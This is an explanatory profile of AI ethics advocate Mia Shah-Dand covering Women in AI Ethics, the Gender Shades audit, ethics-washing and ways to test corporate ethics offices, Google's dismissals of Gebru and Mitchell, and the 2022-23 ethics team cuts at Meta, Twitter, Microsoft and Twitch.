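# Mia Shah-Dand on corporate ethics-washing, ethics team layoffs and AI regulation

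## Who is Mia Shah-Dand, and what shaped her view of AI companies?

Mia Shah-Dand, who also publishes as Mia Dand, is a US-based technology adviser who criticises the way AI companies govern themselves. She runs Lighthouse3, a firm that helps large organisations adopt new technology. In 2018 she founded Women in AI Ethics (WAIE), an initiative best known for its annual list of 100 women working in AI ethics, the field that studies the harm AI systems can do and how to prevent it. She defines the field broadly, and counted civil rights, safety and environmental damage as parts of it in *Let's talk AI ethics*, a Schneider Electric podcast episode from September 2024. Her public record consists mainly of interviews, newsletters and short posts, and much of it concerns AI companies' power to decide for themselves what responsible AI means.

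Ethics-washing means presenting a company as ethical through principles, boards or teams that do not change what it does. It is like a café hanging a sign about cleanliness in its window while leaving its kitchen dirty. A café with a spotless kitchen might hang the same sign, so the sign doesn't show whether the kitchen is clean. Anyone who accuses a company of ethics-washing therefore needs evidence about its products and decisions as well as its slogans.

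Self-regulation means rules that companies write, apply and can withdraw, with no outside enforcement, such as a café's own cleaning rota. Binding regulation means legal duties that a public authority or court can enforce with penalties, such as a hygiene law that lets an inspector fine the café's owner. A responsible-AI team, or AI ethics team, is a group of company staff who look for and try to reduce harms from the company's AI products. Such a team can do honest and useful work, but the company can close it if no law requires it.

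By the early 2020s, companies, governments and non-profits had produced a great many written AI principles, but few had made any real difference, according to an article summarised on the Carnegie Council's *Artificial Intelligence and Equality* page. The Carnegie Council, a New York ethics institute, is not a neutral source here, because Shah-Dand sat on the advisory board of the programme behind that page. Still, the connection places her in a wider group of people who had grown tired of principles without results.

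### From Silicon Valley to Lighthouse3

Shah-Dand came to AI ethics from the technology industry. *Mia Shah-Dand*, an entry in The Org's online directory of company staff, lists three earlier employers. At Google she managed the team that supported online communities for major products. At Symantec, a security software company, she directed digital and social media analytics, and at Hewlett Packard Enterprise she worked on digital strategy and governance. Her own 2018 biography adds eBay and describes her as a marketing leader. This background taught her more about how big organisations adopt new tools and set rules for their use than about how engineers build AI models.

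She told Schneider Electric that she had also been a technology blogger for many years, and that blogging and her corporate jobs had given her a close look at many technology companies. In October 2018, CHAI (2018), an AI research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, called her an "influential technology blogger" when it reported that one of its staff had made her list.

Those years left her suspicious of the idea that AI deserves special treatment. In the podcast she compared AI products to cars. Nobody would buy a car without seat belts or airbags, she said, yet vendors sell AI systems that make things up and leave customers to cope. She recalled that vendors used to label unfinished products as alpha or beta versions and invite people to test them. This slightly overstates the change, because such labels and warnings were still in use in 2022. In an article that year, reprinted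 by WAIE, she noted that OpenAI had released its image generator DALL·E "in beta" and that the makers of a similar tool warned users about social bias. Her better point is that a warning does not fix the product. When she tried the tool with the bias warning, using words such as "expert" and "computer scientist", it drew white men.

Lighthouse3 was founded in February 2014, according to The Org. Shah-Dand told Schneider Electric that her consultants first ask whether a technology serves the client's business goals, and then test whether it performs as the vendor promised. If a vendor advertises 90% accuracy and the client's own trial finds 75%, the product fails. A product that passes goes into a pilot project and, if the pilot succeeds, into wider use.

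Much of the remaining work is administrative, and she cheerfully calls it unglamorous. She tells clients to start by looking for gaps in their existing privacy and compliance policies, and to involve lawyers from the beginning instead of after something goes wrong. She advises companies that want hiring software to involve their personnel and recruiting staff. She has trained personnel analysts to spot how a hiring system can disadvantage applicants through something as ordinary as a postal code.

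The business gives her practical knowledge of what vendors promise and what their products deliver. Her warning that vendors hide their products' flaws may well be right, since sellers seldom advertise defects, but it also gives companies a reason to hire her, because Lighthouse3 sells checks on AI products.

### The study behind her alarm

When Shah-Dand explains how she came to AI ethics, she names one study, *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018). *Gender Shades* tested three commercial programs that label a photographed face male or female. The programs came from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii, which sold its program as Face++. Joy Buolamwini worked at the MIT Media Lab, and Timnit Gebru at Microsoft Research.

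In two collections of photographs that developers used for testing, lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% and 86.2% of the faces. A program could score well on such a collection and still fail badly on darker skin, because the failures would barely lower its average score. So Buolamwini and Gebru assembled a new set of portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Finland, Iceland and Sweden. They chose countries with many women in parliament and with populations towards opposite ends of the range of skin colour. A dermatologist settled each person's place on the Fitzpatrick scale, a six-step skin classification that doctors use to judge cancer risk. The researchers counted the first three steps as lighter and the last three as darker, then split each half by sex. Darker-skinned women were the smallest of the four groups but still made up 21.3% of the set, or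 about 270 people.

All three programs did worst on darker-skinned women, with error rates as high as 34.7%, while none got more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men wrong. The Urban News' *Addressing Gender and Racial Bias in Facial Recognition Technology* gives the error rates for darker-skinned women as close to 35% for IBM, 34.5% for Face++ and 20.8% for Microsoft. For comparison, a coin toss would be wrong half the time. The photographs were easy to classify, since they were official portraits with steady lighting and little variation in pose.

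These numbers describe products from 2017 and 2018. Deborah Raji and Buolamwini tested the programs again for *Actionable Auditing*, published in 2019. Within seven months of the first audit, all three companies had released new versions, and error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. This supports part of Shah-Dand's later case, because the companies made the changes after outsiders had published their failures by name, which suggests that their internal checks had not been enough. It complicates another part, because no new law forced them to make the changes.

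Shah-Dand describes the paper loosely. She told Schneider Electric that it showed facial recognition to be less accurate for Black women than for white men, and spoke of a product accurate only for white men. The programs tested in the paper guessed a person's sex rather than identifying anyone, and Buolamwini and Gebru sorted faces by skin type instead of race because racial categories shift between countries and over time. "Only" is also too strong. The gap was large and the products were plainly unfit for some of the people they would be used on, but Microsoft's program, on the figures above, still labelled about four in five darker-skinned women correctly.

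In Nordic Engineers' *Introducing Mia Dand, founder of Women in AI Ethics* (2022), Shah-Dand traced every failure of AI, including flawed image recognition, to a lack of diversity in the teams that design it. *Gender Shades* measured how the programs performed and did not examine who had built them. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026), a study of bias in newer image generators, attributes the 2018 failure to unbalanced training data and to the way developers evaluated their systems. Shah-Dand could plausibly argue that a more diverse team would have noticed the missing faces sooner, but that is a much weaker claim than saying every AI failure comes from a lack of diversity.

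### How a list became an organisation

Her interest in the subject predates the paper's formal presentation. Lighthouse3's *12 Amazing Women in AI and Ethics to Follow in 2018* went online on 19 February 2018, four days before the conference where the paper appeared, with Buolamwini in first place. Some readers complained that the list left out many deserving people. On 29 October, Shah-Dand published a list of 100, assembled with the help of nominations from women in the field.

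She introduced Lighthouse3's longer list as a follow-up to the first and cited biased algorithms and "killer" robots as reasons for urgency. To qualify, a person had to identify as a woman, work mainly on AI ethics and actively promote it. The list included Buolamwini, Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, a Google researcher.

Shah-Dand has since given other reasons. Northeastern University's *Tina Eliassi-Rad Was Named One of the 100 Most Brilliant Women* reports that she wanted to rebut technology leaders who complained that they could not find accomplished, diverse women to hire. In the 2024 podcast, she connected that motive to *Gender Shades*. She said women were leading the way in pointing out that AI systems were flawed and biased but were not being heard, while the industry kept repeating that there were no women to be found. The accounts are broadly consistent, but the link to the paper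 comes from her later account. The 2018 introduction quotes Buolamwini on the prejudices of people who design AI but does not mention the study.

The advisory board of Women in AI Ethics (WAIE) describes the period more harshly. In a joint statement, not Shah-Dand's alone, the board wrote that few people cared about the subject in 2018 and that women doing the early work were "challenged, harassed, and even fired".

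The first twelve women Shah-Dand listed included employees of Microsoft, Accenture and Hewlett Packard Enterprise, and she praised Microsoft's Mira Lane for helping to build a discipline around ethics there. By the Nordic Engineers interview of September 2022, after Google had dismissed Gebru and Mitchell, her tone towards companies had hardened. She said that technology companies and the researchers they fund control the popular story about AI, and that the industry's single-minded pursuit of profit had harmed marginalised people.

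WAIE grew well beyond a list. It runs a free online directory that helps recruiters and conference organisers find experts, holds public talks and teaches AI classes in libraries. Women in AI Ethics' *5 Year Impact Report* (2024), which Shah-Dand co-edited, counts more than 900 directory entries, over 30 events and more than 3,000 participants between 2018 and 2023. A mentoring scheme that began in 2020 drew about 130 people from 23 countries. These figures measure activity, and don't show how many women found work through the directory or whether any company changed a product because of WAIE.

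Shah-Dand still leads the initiative. Her post *I am giving up*, in which she announced that she would hand it to "a well-rested cis white man", was an April Fools' joke. She served on the selection committee for the 2025 list, and a 2025 speaker biography from DeepFest, an AI conference, describes her as Lighthouse3's chief executive and a teacher of AI literacy at the Brooklyn Public Library. Carnegie Council's *Mia Shah-Dand* page lists her as a former adviser to its Artificial Intelligence & Equality Initiative, which ran from 2019 to 2024. The programme's end may be the only reason she is listed as a former adviser.

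### Who pays for the criticism

WAIE is not separately registered as a charity. It operates under Social Good Fund, a registered Californian non-profit that acts as its fiscal sponsor, which allows it to receive tax-deductible gifts. Lighthouse3's *About the Open directory of 100 Brilliant Women in AI Ethics™* lists Lighthouse3 itself, donations and ticket sales as funding sources. In 2022, WAIE received support from the Ford Foundation and Omidyar Network. The five-year report also includes thanks to the Mozilla Foundation, Microsoft and two companies that sell AI software, Dataiku and Fiddler AI, but gives no amounts.

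Shah-Dand is in an awkward position, though not an unusual one for a consultant who campaigns, because she criticises large companies and also sells advice to them. Her firm helps to pay for the initiative that carries much of her criticism, and the initiative's first list appeared on the firm's website with her business biography underneath. Microsoft, whose program mislabelled a fifth of the darker-skinned women in *Gender Shades*, has both funded WAIE and held an event with it on retraining workers for AI jobs. WAIE, like the corporate ethics teams she worries about, therefore draws part of its support from the industry it wants to change, though none of this shows that a sponsor has softened anything she has said.

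## Why does she distrust companies that write their own ethics rules?

Shah-Dand gave her fullest explanation in the September 2024 podcast with Schneider Electric, an energy management and automation company. She asked whether the host was an ethical person. The host said she liked to think so, and Shah-Dand replied that nearly everyone says that but people draw the line in different places. She is vegetarian, for example, while some of her friends are vegan and others eat meat or only fish. Societies handle such differences by agreeing on common standards, such as human rights and the protection of children. A company that sincerely believes itself ethical may also draw the line wherever suits it, so outsiders can learn little from its sincerity.

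AI vendors "have a vested interest", she said, and nobody sells a product by listing its harms. She attributed some of the misinformation about AI to ignorance rather than deceit. She had read that big companies selling AI tools were warning their own employees to stop typing confidential information into them, though she named no company. She added that the vendors themselves had not understood the danger, so the story fits ignorance at least as well as concealment, but in either case customers aren't told about the danger.

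In Shah-Dand's account, vendors sell customers a "magical box" that they promise will raise productivity, without saying where the training material came from, whether its creators consented, or whether it contains private or biased data. Accuracy trials like those her consultants run can't show whether the people whose writing trained the program agreed to its use, so the buyer has to take the vendor's word for it.

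The best reason for Shah-Dand's distrust, though she doesn't put it quite this way, is that the people a faulty product hurts are often not the people who pay for it. The risk of losing customers gives companies a good reason to fix faults that affect the buyer, and Shah-Dand herself says that companies abandon AI projects that don't make money. But if a hiring program rejects good applicants because of where they live, the employer may never notice, because those applicants go elsewhere. The employer may even be delighted by the time the program saves.

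She said that where no law applies, companies set their own responsible-AI policies, drawing on their internal codes of conduct. She described this as a reality of business and did not condemn it outright, but she rejected rules with no basis outside the company, saying that companies "cannot be just making up their own rules".

She said this after her host mentioned that Schneider Electric had written a set of rules for AI and created a responsible-AI committee. Shah-Dand replied "Amazing" and called it "the right approach" to ground a framework in what is "universally accepted and agreed upon". She also accepted that companies would adapt shared standards to their own circumstances, so their policies would differ somewhat. She therefore approves of some self-regulation, provided that the company takes its principles from law and common standards.

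Nearly everyone agrees that hiring should be fair, but people disagree about whether a fair hiring program picks equal shares of men and women or makes equally few mistakes about each. A company can choose whichever definition its product already meets and still truthfully say that its rules rest on an accepted principle.

Shah-Dand does not use the word "ethics-washing" in the podcast or, it seems, in any statement on record. Her nearest phrase is "many PR-worthy commitments to diversity", from a 2022 article that Women in AI Ethics reprinted in its five-year report. She wrote that despite these commitments, the technology industry was still notoriously homogeneous. Like the charge of ethics-washing, this is a complaint that companies say one thing in public and do another.

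### Who gets to speak for AI ethics?

She also distrusts the people whom companies and funders treat as authorities on ethics. This distrust is the serious subject of *I am giving up*, her mock resignation letter for April Fools' Day, published on the Women in AI Ethics website on 2 April 2024.

In the letter, she describes her ideal successor, whose traits she says she took from the most successful leaders in technology and related non-profits. He finds "a comfortable middle ground on all ethical issues" and is good at "PR-friendly soundbites". He has ties to a prestigious institution or a big technology company, and a record of hiring diverse leaders into secondary positions. Experience with the problems he will work on is welcome but not required. The selection will take place behind closed doors, and an AI agent will deal with any concerns. The joke works because these traits would make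 him pleasant company for an executive without making him likely to tell that executive to cancel a product.

The letter was based on a real suggestion. In May 2023, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI, and Shah-Dand responded in Women in AI Ethics' *Changing the things we cannot accept*. She wrote that one of her advisers had suggested handing her work to a better-funded organisation if hers missed its funding goal. She thought this would be a step backwards because white men led most "ethical AI" organisations, a claim for which she gave no figures. In the letter, a year later, she pretended to take the advice.

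Her harshest accusation of insincerity is also in the 2023 post, where she called technology billionaires' worries about existential risk (threats to humanity's survival) "feigned" and an effective marketing ploy, since none of them intended to stop investing in AI. While it is fair to be suspicious of people who keep funding what they call dangerous, a person can truly fear a technology and still build it in the belief that somebody else otherwise would. She quoted Hinton giving almost exactly that excuse for his own work. He had also given up his job at Google, which suggests that he wasn't voicing his fears to market the company.

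Her claim that money affects who gets heard is better supported. Parviainen, in *Big Tech's Capitalization of AI Ethics*, reports that $75,000 could buy a company sponsorship of a leading 2023 conference on fairness and accountability in computing. The organisers would display the sponsor's logo at the venue and thank the sponsor in their opening and closing remarks. Parviainen also argues that companies can easily drop the scholars they recruit if those scholars resist their business models. Sponsorship doesn't show that a company influenced anyone's research, and researchers disagree about whether they can take such money and stay independent. The same question applies to WAIE, whose funders include Microsoft.

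In January 2024, WAIE's advisory board made a related complaint in a joint statement, rejecting the idea that AI ethics is a technical problem for "experts" with "the right pedigree and elite credentials". Shah-Dand argued in the podcast that women often notice blind spots because so many products were not designed for them. That is a reasonable case for consulting more kinds of people, but a company can ignore what they notice, even if it fills its ethics office with the people Shah-Dand most admires. Google employed both Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell before it dismissed them.

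### How can an outsider tell ethics work from show?

*How Can We Know if You are Serious?* (Biddle, Nelson and Olugbade, 2025) proposes a test for ethics-washing that centres on power. The three researchers, from the Georgia Institute of Technology, searched a large academic database and found only 20 English-language documents with "ethics washing" in their titles, abstracts or keywords. Some definitions depended on a company's intentions and others on its behaviour. Biddle and colleagues chose behaviour because outsiders can observe it. Under their definition, a company that behaves badly without boasting of its ethics may deserve blame, but not for ethics-washing.

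They focus on the symbolic ethics office, which advertises itself as promoting ethical values but doesn't do so. Their main example is the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, which Google announced on 26 March 2019 to help it apply its AI principles. Its members were unpaid outsiders who would meet four times a year and give advice that Google's developers could ignore. Google dissolved the council after nine days, following protests about who was on it. Nobody can know what it would have achieved, but its members would have had no means of stopping a product.

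Biddle and colleagues define power as the ability to make others do what they would not otherwise have done. They borrow a 1971 theory of organisations, in which a department has power when other departments depend on it so heavily that closing it would seriously disrupt the whole organisation. Such a department must, at least to some degree, cope with uncertainty that affects the organisation, be hard to replace, and be central to the organisation's work. A department is central if its work connects with that of other departments and the main business would quickly suffer without it. The more fully a department meets all three conditions, the more power it has.

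Imagine a company that is about to launch a program for scoring recorded job interviews. Nine days before the launch, its ethics office discovers that the program gives low marks to people who stammer and asks for a six-week delay. The head of product thanks the office for its memo and launches on time. The office's staff were conscientious and right about the stammer, but the office was symbolic because the company could launch without its agreement.

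Now suppose the company cannot release the program without the office's signature. The office copes with uncertainty, because nobody knows whether the flaw will lead to lawsuits or lost customers, and the engineers act on the office's judgement of that risk. It is hard to replace, because its staff understand both discrimination and software and nobody else at the company can do the job. It is also central, because launches would stall without it. The engineers fix the program, and the launch slips by six weeks.

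The weakness in this happy version is that the company wrote the rule about the signature and could delete it tomorrow. The office will keep its power only if something makes the company need that signature. Biddle and colleagues suggest that customers might refuse to buy an unchecked product, a government might threaten penalties, or investors and hard-to-replace engineers might threaten to leave. They admit that all of these pressures are hard to sustain, especially in a for-profit company. This supports Shah-Dand's distrust better than anything she said in the podcast, because it explains why a company may drop even a well-designed internal rule when following it would cause an expensive delay.

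Even a powerful office can be part of ethics-washing. The chief executive might waive the office's signature whenever a rival is about to launch, or the company might give two people forty products to check. Worse, managers who are breaking the law might take over the office and use its authority to bury complaints. Biddle and colleagues therefore want outsiders to ask about practice as well as structure. Their questions include whether the office has ever refused to approve a project, how its budget and staff compare with the developers', whether the company can fire the office's members, and whether employees may criticise the company freely.

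They argue that a company that advertises its ethics office owes the public answers to such questions, and that a refusal to answer is a reason to suspect ethics-washing. A refusal is not proof, since a company may take ethics seriously and still handle letters poorly.

Biddle and colleagues consider the complaint that their test is too demanding. In the first version, the head of product might read the memo, feel ashamed and delay the launch voluntarily. They accept that a weak office can do some good in this way, and that having one doesn't prove a company guilty of ethics-washing. But they still call such an office merely performative, which seems wrong when its memo has just kept a discriminatory product off the market. Their test is better understood as measuring whether a company has to listen to its ethics office, since an office that depends on one manager's conscience may be ignored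 next time.

By this standard, Shah-Dand was too quick to praise Schneider Electric. A company could copy human rights law into its policy and still give nobody the authority to stop a launch, and she didn't ask whether the committee had that authority. She could hardly audit the company on a friendly podcast, and nothing in the conversation suggests that the committee is symbolic. But her praise rested on one sentence from the company about itself, and she tells her clients not to trust vendors on that kind of evidence.

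### Can criticism of ethics-washing go too far?

In *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, legal scholar Bietti (2020) accepts that technology companies use the language of ethics to support deregulation and self-regulation. But Bietti warns that disgust at this practice has led to "ethics bashing", in which critics reduce ethics to ethics boards and company schemes, and so dismiss moral philosophy too. This creates a problem for such critics, because the claim that a company wronged job applicants, for example, is a moral claim and needs moral reasons to support it.

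In *Economies of Virtue*, Phan, Goldenfein and colleagues (2022) write that ethics as big technology companies use it "does worse than nothing", because it often helps business carry on as usual. They object to what companies have made of ethics, not to ethics in Bietti's sense, a form of enquiry that aims at a better world. Parviainen thinks that ethics can regain its credibility by examining companies' power and profit motives. When a program that distributes welfare benefits turns out to be biased, for example, the industry tends to offer a more accurate program. An ethicist could ask whether changes to taxes or more cheap housing would help people more.

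Bietti's warning mostly doesn't apply to Shah-Dand, who has spent years promoting people who work in AI ethics and hardly dismisses the subject. It applies more to her satire, which could easily lead a reader to conclude that anyone with a polished manner and a job at a big technology company must be a fake. That would be unfair to the company employees on her own lists.

In March 2026 Edward Harcourt, a philosopher who was then interim director of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, raised a different worry in *Ethics-washing and Us-washing*. He criticizes ethics-washing, comparing it to a clean bill of health from a dishonest doctor. But he also thinks that people who blame AI for everything can end up whitewashing themselves, which he calls "us-washing". They load their own faults onto AI, as a community once loaded its sins onto a scapegoat, and feel clean afterward.

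He gives the example of a notice he once saw taped to a cash register at a railway station, which told staff to smile when they gave change. He argues that people who turned a smile into a customer-service tool should not be surprised that they went on to build chatbots that "commiserate" with the bereaved. He also holds consumers responsible, because they enjoy being served this way.

Harcourt is right that customers help to create the market for such products, and Shah-Dand partly agrees with him. In the podcast she told large organisations that they had "no excuse" for lacking basic privacy and compliance policies, and she worried about departments that adopt AI tools without oversight. She blames buyers as well as sellers, though she says less about ordinary consumers. But the responsibility need not be shared equally. Someone who chats to a machine every evening has chosen to do so,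 whereas the applicant with a stammer did not choose the program that scored the interview and may never learn that it was used.

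## How did she respond when Google and others removed their ethics staff?

On 27 August 2020, Shah-Dand interviewed Timnit Gebru, then co-leader of Google's Ethical AI team, on stage at WAIE's annual event. In the event programme, *Women in AI Ethics Annual Event 2020* (2020), Shah-Dand's firm, Lighthouse3, called for "concrete action to reduce harm".

Shah-Dand first asked Gebru how she was doing, and Rebekah Tweed's write-up for Lighthouse3, *How are you doing?*, takes its title from that question. Gebru talked about police violence, the discrimination she faced after arriving in the United States at sixteen, and a white colleague who had recently called her sexist and racist. She said she no longer believed in allies, only in acts of allyship, and asked the audience to support people who are being targeted. Tweed recorded no complaint about Google from either woman.

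Shah-Dand was already doubtful about companies. In 2018 her firm, Lighthouse3, had published *6 Reasons AI Ethics in Corporations is All Talk and No Action*, an unenthusiastic response to the first corporate ethics codes. But she still gave people inside those companies a platform. The 2020 event also produced an interview with Alex Hanna, another Google ethics researcher. Gebru lost her job a little over three months later.

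### How Gebru and Mitchell left Google

The dispute began with a research paper that Gebru had written with colleagues inside and outside Google. It warned about large language models, the programs trained on enormous amounts of text that now power chatbots, citing their energy use, the prejudices they absorb from that text, and the risk that readers mistake fluent writing for understanding. MIT Technology Review (2020) pointed out that such models were central to Google's business.

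Megan Kacholia, a Google vice-president, wanted Gebru to withdraw the paper or take the Google employees' names off it. According to WIRED (2021), Gebru titled her written reply "Addressing Feedback from the Ether at Google" because she still did not know who had objected. She then set out conditions for removing her name.

Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* reproduces emails from both sides. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, wrote that internal reviewers needed two weeks but had received the paper only a day before its deadline. He also said it ignored relevant work on making language models more efficient and less biased. He said one of Gebru's conditions was that Google reveal everyone it had consulted about the paper and what they had said.

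Gebru had written that if Google refused, she would work out a leaving date. Dean told staff that Google accepted "her decision to resign". The Next Web (2020) reported that Gebru denied resigning. She said Google had fired her over an email to colleagues in which she accused it of "silencing marginalized voices". Margaret Mitchell, who led the team with her, said its members had started using the word "resignated".

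The two accounts differ mainly over what to call Gebru's departure. She threatened to leave and proposed to negotiate a date, but Google ended her employment sooner than she had offered to go, citing her email to colleagues. "Fired" is therefore the better word, even if Google had some reason to think she was leaving. By 15 December, more than 2,600 Google employees and 4,300 other people had signed a petition against her dismissal, according to MIT Technology Review.

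Gebru, a leader of Google's own ethics team, had concluded that persuasion from inside was not working. In her email, she told colleagues to stop writing internal documents about diversity because the documents made no difference, and to think about what pressure outsiders could apply. She gave the example of the Congressional Black Caucus, which she believed had pushed technology companies into publishing staff diversity figures.

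Google then fired Mitchell on 19 February 2021, after investigating her for five weeks. Tech Brew's *Google Fires Another AI Ethics Leader* (2021) reported that she had used an automated script to search her emails for evidence of discrimination against Gebru. Google said that she had broken its code of conduct and security rules by removing confidential documents and other employees' private data. In a tweet quoted in Bloomberg News' *Google fires researcher Meg Mitchell, escalating AI saga* (2021), Mitchell wrote that firing Gebru had caused "a domino effect of trauma" and that Google was increasingly punishing the team for it.

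Both explanations could be right. Many companies would dismiss a manager who copied confidential files, and a company in a public row with that manager's team has an extra reason to enforce the rule strictly. Outsiders can't easily tell which reason mattered more, because Google held the evidence, ran the investigation and chose the penalty.

Google removed two leaders of its ethics team but kept the team, putting its researchers under Marian Croak, a senior engineer. Fortune (2021) covered that change alongside Mitchell's dismissal. Several of the companies that made cuts in 2022 and 2023 instead closed whole teams.

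### What Shah-Dand said about Google

WAIE's December summit opened the day after Gebru's departure. Shah-Dand was scheduled to give the opening remarks, and the programme listed "Careers & Opportunities in AI Ethics" as one of the themes (Women in AI Ethics, 2020). In "We Stand With Timnit", a post on the Women in AI Ethics blog, the writer begins by expressing astonishment that a summit they had helped to plan would have to discuss "the firing of one of the most preeminent" people in the field. The writer was probably Shah-Dand, who used the same first-person voice in a neighbouring post about founding the list, but the blog's index gives no name.

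She responded under her own name in a year-end newsletter from Lighthouse3, telling readers that "ethical actions speak louder than eloquent speeches". She put Gebru's departure first under the heading "The AI Ethics Crisis". One article she linked to argued that companies like Google can co-opt or silence criticism of their own AI systems. Another questioned whether AI ethics research funded by big technology companies could be objective. These passages are unattributed in the newsletter, so they are better evidence of what she thought her readers should see than of her own views.

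In February 2021, another Lighthouse3 newsletter went further. It opened with Google's dismissal of Gebru and Mitchell and Facebook's decision to block Australians from sharing news, and suggested that "it may be time" to rein in big tech. Facebook had imposed the block because Australia was about to pass a law that could make it pay news publishers, and it restored news within days, after the government agreed to amend the bill. The newsletter is unsigned, so the suggestion is that of Shah-Dand's firm and can't be quoted as her own words.

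The comparison is rough, but in both cases a large company used its power against people who had challenged it. Gebru and Mitchell had challenged their employer, and could do little afterwards except protest in public. Australia's parliament could write a law, yet Facebook still won changes to it. The Australian case supports the concern about corporate power in the newsletter, and suggests that reining in a company takes more than announcing a law. The newsletter didn't specify what reining in would involve, and Shah-Dand's views on legislation come mostly from later statements.

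Around April 2021, Shah-Dand and her team wrote of "growing evidence that a racist, sexist tech culture leads to unethical AI". They linked to a report that Samy Bengio, a Google research manager, was resigning after the dismissals. His resignation is evidence that a senior colleague had lost patience with Google, or at least wanted to leave, but neither it nor the dismissals show that Google's workplace culture had produced a harmful product. To show that, someone would have to trace a fault in a product back to the way the company treated its staff.

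She also kept inviting Gebru back. The programme in Whistleblowing International Network's *100 Brilliant Women in AI Ethics* (2021) lists Shah-Dand as the opening speaker at WAIE's summit on 2 December 2021, exactly a year after Gebru left Google. Gebru followed with a keynote, "Holding Big Tech Accountable". The event also covered whistleblower protection. On the same day, Gebru launched the Distributed AI Research Institute, a non-profit for AI research outside the technology companies.

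Shah-Dand explained the dismissals most clearly on 5 May 2023, in the Women in AI Ethics essay she wrote after Geoffrey Hinton left Google. She wrote that Gebru and Mitchell "were fired from Google for pointing out the risks" of large language models. This fairly summarizes how the dispute with Gebru began, though it leaves out Gebru's conditions and the email to colleagues. It describes Mitchell's case less well, because although she had also worked on the paper, Google dismissed her over the files. She was searching her emails for evidence about how Google had treated Gebru.

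Shah-Dand contrasted Gebru and Mitchell with Hinton, who, she wrote, was "in no danger of retaliation" because he planned to go on saying good things about Google. She quoted the scholar Safiya Noble, who said she knew people who had given similar warnings without first collecting $44 million, the sum Google had paid for Hinton's company. The contrast is real, since Gebru and Mitchell criticised Google's technology while they worked there and Hinton waited until he had left. But his choice also supports her case about self-regulation, because one of the most eminent researchers in the field thought he had to resign to speak freely.

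Shah-Dand proposed hiring women and funding ethics work led by people from minorities. Funding independent groups would help with the problem Google had exposed, because a technology company can't dismiss the staff of an institute it doesn't own. Gebru's and Mitchell's time at Google had shown that hiring alone would not help.

In a January 2024 statement, the board of Women in AI Ethics (WAIE) recalled that women in the field had been fired, but named neither the women nor their employers. Many readers will have thought of Google, though the statement seems to place the firings around 2018, more than two years before Gebru's. The board was writing about the press's interest in the list, which arose from the alleged personal conduct of a woman who had once appeared on it. The board complained that journalists had ignored the women's work for years and noticed the list only when there was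 a scandal.

That April, Women in AI Ethics published *The AI Ethics Revolution*, a timeline of women's contributions to the field, under the byline "WAIE writer". The timeline, as quoted in RAI Toolkit's *The AI Ethics Revolution*, aimed to record these women's contributions and "most importantly their sacrifices", which the excitement about AI had overshadowed. Shah-Dand's April Fools' resignation letter has the same byline above her signature, so she may have written the timeline too, but it is safer to attribute it to her organisation.

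### The cuts of 2022 and 2023

The two people Google dismissed had quarrelled with the company. Over seven months in 2022 and 2023, four other companies cut teams whose members had no reported disputes with their employers.

Meta disbanded its responsible innovation team in September 2022. The team's roughly two dozen engineers, ethicists and others looked for possible harms in new products. Meta told *The Wall Street Journal* that it remained committed to the team's goals and that most of its members would do similar work elsewhere in the company, although it did not guarantee them jobs.

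In November, a week after buying Twitter, Elon Musk dismissed about half of its staff, including nearly all of its machine-learning ethics team. He said he had no choice because the company was losing more than $4 million a day. In 2021 the team had published evidence that Twitter's automatic photo-cropping tool slightly favoured white faces over Black ones and women over men, and Twitter had largely stopped using the tool.

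Microsoft's ethics and society team had about 30 members in 2020. They helped product designers turn the company's written AI principles into practical decisions. A reorganisation in October 2022 moved most of them to other groups and left about seven. In March 2023, Microsoft eliminated the rest of the team as part of a plan to cut 10,000 jobs. Twitch, Amazon's video-streaming company, cut its responsible-AI team the same month while laying off more than 400 people. According to the *Financial Times*, it then made every team working on AI products responsible for dealing with bias.

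Shah-Dand is not known to have commented publicly on any of these four cuts. Her May 2023 essay, published weeks after the last one, does not mention them.

The cuts alone don't show that companies had turned against ethics, since all but Meta's were part of much larger layoffs, and companies that need to save money often close small teams outright. Still, the ethics teams fared worse than their colleagues. Microsoft cut 10,000 jobs, less than 5% of its workforce, but eliminated its entire ethics and society team. Twitter kept about half of its staff but almost none of its ethics researchers. If executives had thought these teams essential, they would presumably have looked harder for savings elsewhere.

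### Did Microsoft lose its oversight or move it?

Microsoft replied that hundreds of other employees still worked on responsible AI. Some belonged to its Office of Responsible AI, which sets company-wide rules, and others worked in the engineering groups that build its products. In May 2023 it counted nearly 350 people, so the reply was true, but only 129 of them did this work full time, and the rest did it as one part of their job.

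There is also some evidence that the remaining office had influence. In June 2022, Microsoft published a new responsible-AI standard and announced that it would withdraw face-analysis features intended to infer people's emotions, age and gender. *Gender Shades* had tested this kind of gender labelling. A company whose ethics work was only for show would be unlikely to remove features that customers were already using.

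The criticism of Microsoft comes from former members of the team it closed. The journalists Zoë Schiffer and Casey Newton reported that in 2022 the team had warned about Bing Image Creator, a program that makes pictures from written descriptions. Given an artist's name, it could produce images that were hard to tell from the artist's own work. The team proposed blocking the names of living artists. Employees said Microsoft launched the program in test countries without doing so, while Microsoft said it had changed the program in response to the team's concerns.

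Schiffer and Newton also obtained a recording of the meeting about the October reorganisation. John Montgomery, a Microsoft vice-president, told the team that senior executives were pressing hard to get OpenAI's newest models to customers very quickly. He said the ethics work was moving into the product teams and was not going away. He may well have meant it, but the product teams would now have to do that work under the same pressure.

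An advantage of moving ethics staff into product groups is that they would hear about problems sooner, because they would sit with the engineers every day. Researchers at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI interviewed 25 people who worked on AI ethics in technology companies. The institute reports that product teams sometimes refused to work with the ethics team or asked for its opinion only shortly before a launch. Ethics staff lacked the authority to insist on a review. If engineers could ignore the central team, closing it may have done less harm than the headlines suggested.

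But the same interviews give a reason to worry about the reorganisation itself. Ethics staff couldn't order product teams to listen, so they got things done by patiently building good relations with them. Stanford HAI (2023) lists frequent reorganisation among the main obstacles to their work. An ethicist who has spent a year winning over an engineering manager loses most of the benefit when either moves. Microsoft's team went from 30 people to seven and then to none, so few of those relationships can have survived intact.

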